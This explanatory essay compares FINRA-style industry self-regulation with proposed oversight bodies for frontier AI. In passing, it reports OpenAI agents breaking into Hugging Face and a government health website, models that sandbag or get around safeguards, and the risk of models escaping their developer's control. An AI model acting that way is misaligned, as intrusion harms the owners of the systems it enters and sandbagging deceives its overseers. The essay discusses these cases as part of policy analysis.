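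FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), opened in 1939, and membership was voluntary for decades. From 1964 the SEC regulated non-member dealers itself, until Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 and required them to join. A firm that resigns today has to give up its business. The bank clearinghouses never had this much power over firms, since New York's trust companies competed with member banks for years without joining.

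### Who pays and who governs

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 people registered to work for them. The firms pay most of the cost. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.623 billion, two-thirds of it from regulatory fees that depend on a firm's income, trading volume and number of registered staff. Another quarter comes from charges for services such as licensing exams, and the rest mainly from stock exchanges that hire FINRA to watch their markets. FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC.

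A body that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to impose too many. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA fined its members $74.2 million in 2025, less than 5% of its operating revenue. It budgets as if fines will bring in nothing, and it does not base anyone's pay on them. Fines still cover some technology and training that members' fees would otherwise fund.

The opposite danger is that members will underfund their own inspectors. FINRA returned $150 million of its 2024 and 2025 fees to members and planned to cut operating expenses by about 10% in 2026. It attributes the rebates to unexpectedly heavy trading and the cut to staff buyouts and better technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the board that approved these decisions includes executives of the firms that received the money.

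That board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for the public and one for FINRA's chief executive. Members elect seven of the industry governors, three of them from small firms. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. The board, not the public, appoints them from candidates put forward by its own nominating committee. They outnumber the industry governors by only one, so the vote is tied if the chief executive sides with the industry. The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large member firm.

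### How a rule about home offices passed

FINRA requires firms to inspect their own offices, which traditionally meant sending someone to visit. During the pandemic, when many brokers worked from home, FINRA temporarily let firms inspect remotely. Its staff then drafted a plan for a longer trial, and its board approved the plan.

FINRA filed the proposal with the SEC in 2022, withdrew it, and filed a revised version in 2023. The SEC publishes such proposals for public comment and decides whether they are consistent with securities law. State regulators objected that an inspector on a video call could miss misconduct. The SEC approved the trial in November 2023, and the trial began in July 2024. Firms that took part had to send FINRA data about their inspections.

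Nearly two years later, FINRA was satisfied enough with the results to seek a permanent rule (Shaw, 2026, *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages*). Its board approved the rule in June 2026, and FINRA has to file it with the SEC and go through the same process again.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) praises SROs for their speed and wants AI developers to copy the model. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas says that larger revisions often take a few months, but the trial of remote inspections took more than a year from first filing to approval, even though it only relaxed a rule and most firms wanted it.

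### The case against Alpine Securities

In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 examinations of member firms that it had scheduled according to risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. Its staff can compel a member to hand over documents and testify. If they think a case deserves formal discipline, they tell the firm the likely charges and the main evidence, and the firm can reply in writing.

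If the firm contests the charges, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals. Industry members sit on the council, and its chair for 2026 is the chief compliance officer of a member firm, according to Berthel Fisher's *Kim Chapman Elected Chair of FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council* (2026).

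Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, went to court before completing this process. In 2022 FINRA penalised it for alleged misconduct that included unauthorised trading and misuse of clients' funds, and ordered it to stop certain practices, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Appellate Court Blocks Finra Expelling Alpine Securities*. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution did not allow a private body to have this much power. FINRA's enforcement staff then accused Alpine of disobeying the order and opened a fast-track case to expel it.

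An expulsion under this procedure could take effect before the SEC had reviewed it. A federal district court refused to intervene, but in July 2023 the appeals court in Washington, DC, temporarily stopped FINRA while it considered Alpine's appeal (Shumaker 2025). In November 2024 the appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine had let the deadline for seeking review pass.

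### Why the Constitution requires a supervisor

The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that Congress may give governmental authority to a private body only if an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, reject or modify what the body does.

Two Supreme Court decisions about coal show that companies may help regulate their industry if the government has the final say. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers agree on working hours that would bind their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a government commission decided whether to accept them.

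FINRA's rules fit the second pattern because the SEC approves them and can, in the words of the statute, "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. FINRA's fast-track expulsions fitted it less well because they could take effect before the SEC reviewed them. Nearly every securities firm has to be a member, so an expelled firm has to close, and it may have no business left if the SEC later decides in its favour.

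The ruling was narrow. The law blog Notice & Comment notes that the judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because a later review could not undo it. They let the fast-track hearing go ahead, though one judge would have stopped the whole proceeding, and they did not decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's officials. The decision was also preliminary, since it concerned which side would probably win. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, so FINRA kept most of its powers, but the larger constitutional questions remain open.

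Some courts have suggested that a supervising agency must be able to rewrite a private body's rules as well as veto them. In 2022 an appeals court struck down the law that empowered horse racing's national rule-maker because the agency overseeing it could only accept or reject its proposals. Within weeks, Congress gave the agency the power to change the rules.

The SEC has less control when FINRA is too lenient. On appeal, it can uphold, reduce or cancel a penalty, but it cannot increase one. To punish a firm more heavily than FINRA did, the SEC has to bring its own case under federal law. The SEC also can't use its veto to make FINRA propose a rule. It can add the rule itself, but according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, it rarely edits SRO rules.

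The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American electricity grid, has a more direct way to deal with missing rules. It can order the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that writes reliability standards under its supervision, to propose a standard on a particular subject. In March 2014, about a year after gunmen fired on a Californian substation, the commission gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and the commission approved the standard that November. If NERC had proposed a weak standard, though, the commission could only have sent it back, because it cannot write the standard itself, as the SEC could.

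### The missing eighths

SEC supervision did not prevent the worst scandal in the NASD's history. In the early 1990s the NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. A dealer quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, both in eighths of a dollar, and earned the difference.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths of a dollar. If dealers quote only in quarters, the gap between the buying and selling prices is at least 25 cents, but if they use every eighth, it can be 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them could therefore pay $125 more. Each dealer profited from the wider gap as long as the others did not undercut it.

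The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to investigate and enforce its rules adequately, and that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that the resulting settlement contained 14 undertakings. One required substantial independent representation in the NASD's governance, and another protected an internal audit office that reported to a committee whose members came mostly from outside the industry. The NASD also had to spend $100 million over five years to improve surveillance and enforcement. It gave up its ownership of Nasdaq in 2006.

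This was a clear case of capture, because the dealers' joint interest was opposed to their customers'. The SEC had supervised the NASD for more than half a century by then, but two academics exposed the pattern, using records of dealers' quotes. They could not have done the same with INPO's grades, because those are secret.

### What FINRA missed at Madoff's firm

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in December 2008 to running a decades-long fraud. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion, almost all of it fictitious. His brokerage belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA, whose examiners visited it regularly. But he ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers.

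That explains part of the failure. A committee appointed by FINRA's board reported in 2009 that examiners had still come across facts they should have pursued. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers in response to the scandal. Congress later considered a bill to put investment advisers under an SRO as well, but did not pass it.

The Madoff case is a poor argument for replacing FINRA with a government agency, because the SEC knew more than FINRA did and still missed the fraud. The SEC had authority over Madoff's advisory business, and its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about his operation since 1992. Thomas suggests that Madoff could hide because there were thousands of broker-dealers to watch, but this doesn't explain why the SEC missed him.

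### Brokers who offend again

Ordinary misconduct is a better test of FINRA than one exceptional fraud. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of all financial advisers registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some firms the share was above 15 per cent. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

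About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. In total, about 72% of offenders either kept their jobs or soon found new ones in the industry. The firms that hired them already tended to employ more offenders. Customers can look up a broker's record in a free FINRA database, but misconduct was more common in counties with older and less educated people, who may be less likely to check.

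In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm, suspended 235 people and barred 187 from the industry, or about three in every 10,000 of those registered. That rate can't be compared directly with the 7%, which includes offences from whole careers and complaints that firms settled with customers, many of which would not justify a ban. But if past offenders are five times as likely to offend, FINRA could probably prevent a good deal of harm by watching them more closely or removing more of them. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set aside money that they cannot withdraw without its permission.

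The study shows that compulsory membership and the power to ban people are not enough to keep repeat offenders out. It does not show that a government agency would have done better, because every broker in it worked under the same system.

### Captured, opaque or too harsh?

The best argument for FINRA is its capacity. Its 970 scheduled examinations in 2025 equaled about 30% of the number of its member firms. In the early 2020s the SEC, whose budget depends on Congress, was examining roughly 15% a year of the investment advisers it regulates directly. The two kinds of firm are different, and a count of examinations doesn't measure their quality, but FINRA's guaranteed income does seem to pay for more frequent inspection. According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly reviewed the SRO model and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has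 some interest in that conclusion, because it would have to do much of FINRA's work if it decided otherwise.

Lawyers who represent investors believe FINRA has become too friendly to the industry. PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* reports testimony that FINRA's current reforms amount to "securities industry appeasement." According to the testimony, the reforms are partly a reaction to lawsuits and to Project 2025, a conservative plan to abolish FINRA and move its work into the SEC. One complaint was that FINRA had, without asking for public comment, narrowed the pool of people who can arbitrate investors' disputes.

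InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's count showing that disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025. This could reflect leniency, better behaviour or a change in which cases FINRA pursues. The number has been falling for a decade, so the current reforms cannot fully explain the decline.

Member firms complain that FINRA is opaque and heavy-handed. In June 2026 it published a review of its enforcement by a former SEC commissioner and a law professor, who made 24 recommendations. Mondaq's *FINRA’s Review Of Its Enforcement Program* says they proposed letting firms challenge excessive demands for information before a neutral decision-maker and setting a general five-year limit on bringing cases. Thomas adds that people under investigation lack protections like those of the Fifth Amendment,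 which lets a person refuse to give self-incriminating testimony to the government. These are reasonable demands of a body that can end someone's career, but some of them would make it slower and harder to catch offenders.

The evidence that FINRA is hard on small firms is weaker. The number of member firms has fallen for years, while the number of registered representatives reached a record 639,723 at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026). Compliance has fixed costs that a large firm can spread over more staff, and FINRA's annual charge per representative falls as a firm grows. But technology and mergers also favour large firms, and the figures do not separate these causes.

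In November 2026, FINRA filed a proposal to give the industry a majority on its board. Industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two, and could also hold majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflicts behind the 1996 settlement, and that professional staff, independent adjudicators and the SEC would still protect its independence.

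Selling Nasdaq ended the conflict between running a market and policing it. But the SEC also objected in 1996 to dealers' influence over the body that regulated them, and the sale did not change who FINRA regulates. The proposal would rely more on the SEC to check FINRA, even though the SEC has become less independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Thomas notes, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The SEC has to rule on both the new board structure and a separate request to release FINRA from the 1996 undertaking about who sits on its board and committees.

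## Plans for an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI

In mid-2026, Google, the US Treasury secretary and the legal researcher Mark Thomas each backed a version of FINRA for frontier AI developers. Thomas cites two cases in which competition weakened developers' precautions against a shared hazard. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," and OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. A developer that tests for an extra month may lose customers to its rivals, while much of the benefit of that testing goes to other people.

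Developers also share a reputation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that people get very scared at any suggestion that some companies might "not do the right thing," according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

The companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. By April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. The forum helps its members coordinate how they manage risks, but it cannot make a company join, open its models to inspection or delay a release. No government agency supervises it. In these respects it resembles Responsible Care in its first decade, and xAI's absence suggests that a developer can stay out without serious consequences.

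### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up under federal oversight, and industry would provide most of its money. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class." Its developer would then share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests about every quarter and eventually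 write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them.

All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were reliable enough, or how long the voluntary stage might last. During that stage, a company could release a model that had failed. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a company could also hand over its model the day before launch.

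The most ambitious part of the plan, mentioned in a single clause, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. Hassabis does not say what would trigger a slowdown, and he proposes no penalty for a company that refuses.

Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that several rivals praised the idea, including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Their support matters because a voluntary body needs the largest companies to join, but they gave it before anyone had set a fee or written a test.

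### Adding a supervisor

In June, Google published its own framework, in which it proposed a body structured like FINRA and named it a "FARO." In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing. The proposal would create an independent regulator for frontier AI that would report to the SEC.

The government and the companies both had reason to want a regular procedure. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas presents his design, which is much more detailed than the other plans, as an alternative to such improvisation.

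Thomas would require any company to join if it has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30,000 such chips would need about three months to reach that total. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, whereas it must build and test a model to learn whether the model crosses Hassabis's benchmark thresholds. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Thomas would let the supervising agency, not the industry body, revise the threshold, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves.

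In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. By July he preferred elected industry seats, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA, by contrast, has since asked to move to an industry majority on its own board.

A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. This rule would stop the companies from installing their friends, but it would also let them reject anyone they dislike. A candidate known to favour precautions that cost the companies more than they save, such as the second precaution in the five-firm example, might never win the industry governors' support.

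Thomas proposes a partial remedy for this. The supervising agency could ask the body to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. He expects that without this threat the body would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. The agency would have to seek public comment and give reasons, and companies could challenge it in court. These limits would protect the body from political interference, but they would also slow the agency when the industry was stalling.

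The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, within upper and lower limits set by Congress. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so 300 of them would cost $300 million a year. If computing suppliers took in $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would cover those salaries. A single developer could not cut off the inspectors' funding by withholding its fee. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power as well as developing models, so some of the companies under inspection would still collect and pay the levy.

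The body's staff would examine how companies choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and orders to withdraw a model. Thomas argues that members would support enforcement because each rule costs some companies less than others, so some member always gains from applying it to a rival. But a group of perhaps a dozen members could also agree to enforce the rules leniently against one another.

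### From a federal plan to a voluntary one

The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the order, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

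Both accounts rely on The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a body by early 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had confirmed nine days before the report that the three were working on a body modelled on FINRA, so the plan's existence is well established. The details are less certain because The Information's sources were anonymous.

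According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

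The reports did not describe any enforcement powers. A body with FINRA's tasks but without compulsory membership, SEC oversight or the power to expel members would have much less influence than FINRA. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation. As of early December, the three companies had apparently not launched the proposed body.

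On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do, create an internal team for this, work with outside auditors and appoint an independent committee to oversee the team. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

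In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a task force on the subject. It met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
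| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The accord covers both Meta and xAI. The Frontier Model Forum did not include xAI, and the planned authority was expected to leave Meta out at first. But under the accord each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment, and the auditors may start work a month before the standards are due.

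The accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent might ask why the developer had no outside auditor when six large companies had promised to hire one.

### Amodei's case for a federal agency

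Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have legal power over frontier models, although his company is also helping to plan the voluntary authority. He makes the free-riding argument in an essay of 30 November, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

His proposals, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes them, would apply earlier in a model's development than Hassabis's. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

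An incident at OpenAI supports the earlier start. A group of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to 李, this happened during a security test. A review in the last 30 days before a model's release would do little to prevent accidents while the company is still testing it.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, gives the government less power than a reader of the essay might expect. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously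 injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

This bill differs from the final stage of Hassabis's plan mainly in who bears the burden of proof. In that stage, a model would have to pass its tests before release, so an inconclusive result would delay the company's release. Under the draft bill, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, and an inconclusive result could leave the public exposed to the danger. Registered outside evaluators would have to report any imminent danger they found to the department within 72 hours.

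David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. This objection is weak against the draft bill, because the Anthropic framework behind it leaves small companies out. A developer of very large models falls under it only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The objection would be stronger if later rules covered the many businesses that adapt a model for their own use. Safety advocates reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, particularly when users can remove their safeguards.

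Thomas concedes that Congress could give a federal agency most of an industry body's advantages, including a levy, flexible hiring and faster rule-making. He doubts that it would, because Congress does not normally let civil servants earn $1 million. He also argues that an industry body's board would be more independent of politics, now that the president can dismiss agency heads at will. That independence would be limited under his design, since the agency above the board would still answer to the president.

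Amodei worries that government moves too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. An agency that slow would be writing tests for models that companies had already replaced.

Congress had not passed any of this by December. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would apply from the same 10²⁶ threshold that Thomas uses and stop states from imposing their own duties on developers, such as audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough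 and have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

### Who would write the rules

| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who can override them | What a company loses by breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Nobody outside the forum | Little beyond its standing with other members |
| Hassabis | A standards body with independent experts on its board | An unspecified federal overseer | Nothing at first, later access to the US market |
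| Treasury, as reported | A FINRA-style body | The SEC | Not reported |
| Thomas | Expert staff, with approval from a mostly independent board | A federal agency, which can also write rules | Time for extra tests, fines, or the right to offer the model |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported | A body founded by three developers | No government agency | Not settled |
| White House accord | Each company, within broad commitments | Nobody with legal power to do so | Nothing directly |
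| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress sets duties, companies write their safety plans | Congress and the courts | The right to release or use the model, if a judge agrees |

Companies have the most control under the forum, the planned authority and the accord, the three arrangements that need no new law. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models and what their developers must do. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to undergo its first evaluations. That would spare them the cost but could leave them without a say in standards that might later apply to them.

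Independent directors give the public more protection, but only if the companies can't control who is appointed or how much information the directors receive. Hassabis's board would include outsiders, but he does not say how many or who would choose them. Thomas specifies both and gives the agency a way to act if the directors do not. Under his plan, the government could respond to a weak rule by writing a stronger one without going back to Congress. No other plan in the table allows this, unless the Treasury proposal would give the SEC the same power it has over FINRA.

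### Five objections and the replies to them

A few days after the Treasury proposal became public, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raised five problems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had advised the government's standards institute on AI. They thought a body like FINRA could work, but that the plans left out most of what would determine whether it did.

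The first problem is independence. The three critics compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. A levy like Thomas's would be safer because a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient evaluator, but the industry would still have collective influence. The critics would therefore use only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and let companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division seems practical because writing a definition costs much less than running large-scale tests. It would still be hard to find people with no ties to the companies to write the definitions, since much of the expertise is there.

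Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for brokerage. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Outsiders could not check the body's work if the government classified too much, but a foreign government might discover a danger first if the body avoided sensitive tests. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and the national laboratories, which already handle secrets. That would protect the findings, but it leaves open how much the public would learn about a model that failed. INPO's secret grades are a warning against telling the public too little, although publishing a reactor's bad grade does not teach anyone how to damage the reactor.

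Foreign governments may not accept the verdict of an American body funded by American companies. Hassabis calls his plan a starting point for international standards, but other countries are already making their own arrangements. In November, Australia announced that it would legislate compulsory protections and create a regulator to enforce them. On the same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed a separate declaration that promises some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it.

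Evaluators also need access to models and enough staff who know how to test them. Companies grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so they can refuse an evaluator who found too many problems last time. They could still do so under Hassabis's voluntary stage, whereas Thomas would legally require them to grant access. The million-dollar salaries he proposes should help with recruitment, but staff could still hope to return to a developer later.

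The last objection is that the tests are immature. Benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a developer can change a model after it passes. Hassabis's quarterly updates and unseen tests address the first of these problems, but tests can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will act dangerously about 100 times a day. A pass would be useful evidence, but the body would also need to keep monitoring models after their release, as INPO now does with reactors between visits.

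### Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so the risk for AI companies depends on what they agree to do. If they share a test for biological dangers, each can still decide what to build and when to sell it, and a court would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement not to release a new model before March, or not to train one above a certain size, limits what customers can buy and looks much more like a cartel restricting output, even if the companies are sincere about safety.

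A sincere concern for safety is not much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court ruled against the society and refused to create a general exception for potentially dangerous goods and services. Developers who wanted to agree on a slowdown would face a similar difficulty, because they would be arguing that competition has become dangerous.

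The White House reportedly told three developers to agree on standards among themselves, but such informal encouragement would not exempt them from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support gasoline prices, even if government employees had known about it and tacitly approved it.

Thomas proposes a statute that would let members coordinate on safety under an agency's supervision, as dealers do through FINRA. He suggests that, until Congress passes one, the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and shield the participants from antitrust liability. The companies could then write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. The government could give developers a commercial reason to take part by buying AI only from those that followed the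 approved standards.

An exemption would also make it harder for a smaller rival to sue over unfair rules, as Hydrolevel sued the engineers' society over its boiler code. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He says he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere signed the same international declaration as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes his stated position more credible.

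Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to develop, so the added cost of compliance would not keep many competitors out. That is persuasive about fees and tests of ordinary length, but less so about a rule that requires a technique only the largest companies have, or a delay too long for a start-up to survive. Congress could reduce the danger by giving joint tests and incident reports a general exemption, while requiring the agency to approve each agreement that delays a release.

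### Foreign and openly released models

A body that covered only American companies would give foreign rivals the same advantage that free-riders have over members. Hassabis would apply the tests to any frontier model, whatever its origin. Thomas would do the same but would not let foreign developers vote on the rules or join the board. Some tests would require American security clearances, which foreign nationals cannot obtain, and he doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company help regulate the American market.

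If a foreign model runs on its developer's computers, Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies and resellers from offering it until the industry body had certified it. A determined individual could still reach it through a foreign website, but the rule would be harder to evade for businesses, which he believes account for most of the use and much of the risk. In the long run, he favours an idea from Google's paper that each country should test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Countries would first have to trust each other's tests.

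Openly released models are harder to oversee because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and alter them. Thomas proposes that the government keep a register of open models that have passed publicly funded tests. A business could deploy only a registered model and would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. This might work for hospitals and banks, which have reputations to protect and premises that can be inspected, but it would do little to stop criminals from running altered copies on their own machines.

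Testing before release is more important for an open model than for a closed one. A developer that finds a dangerous fault can switch off a closed model, but can't recall an open model's weights once people have downloaded them.

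## Outside evaluators and licensed verifiers for AI

A few small organisations already test frontier models at the developers' invitation, while companies and politicians argue over a standards body. The best known is METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models before release. They have found problems that developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

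### Testing by invitation

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms the company usually offers outside evaluators. Evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement and get an early version of the model. For some tests, OpenAI also provides a version that answers harmful requests, because refusals can hide a model's ability to do things like explain how to make a virus. Some evaluators can read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators regardless of what they find, and some decline.

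OpenAI reviews and approves what evaluators publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its sample contract treats an unreleased model's outputs, and anything the evaluator discovers by using the model, as confidential. This could make the findings that matter most to the public the hardest to publish. If an evaluator found a problem so bad that OpenAI shelved the model, the evaluator would still need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone, because the model would remain unreleased.

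METR takes no payment for evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. Developers therefore have no evaluation fees to withhold, but they can stop inviting METR to evaluate their models.

Developers also decide how much an evaluator sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

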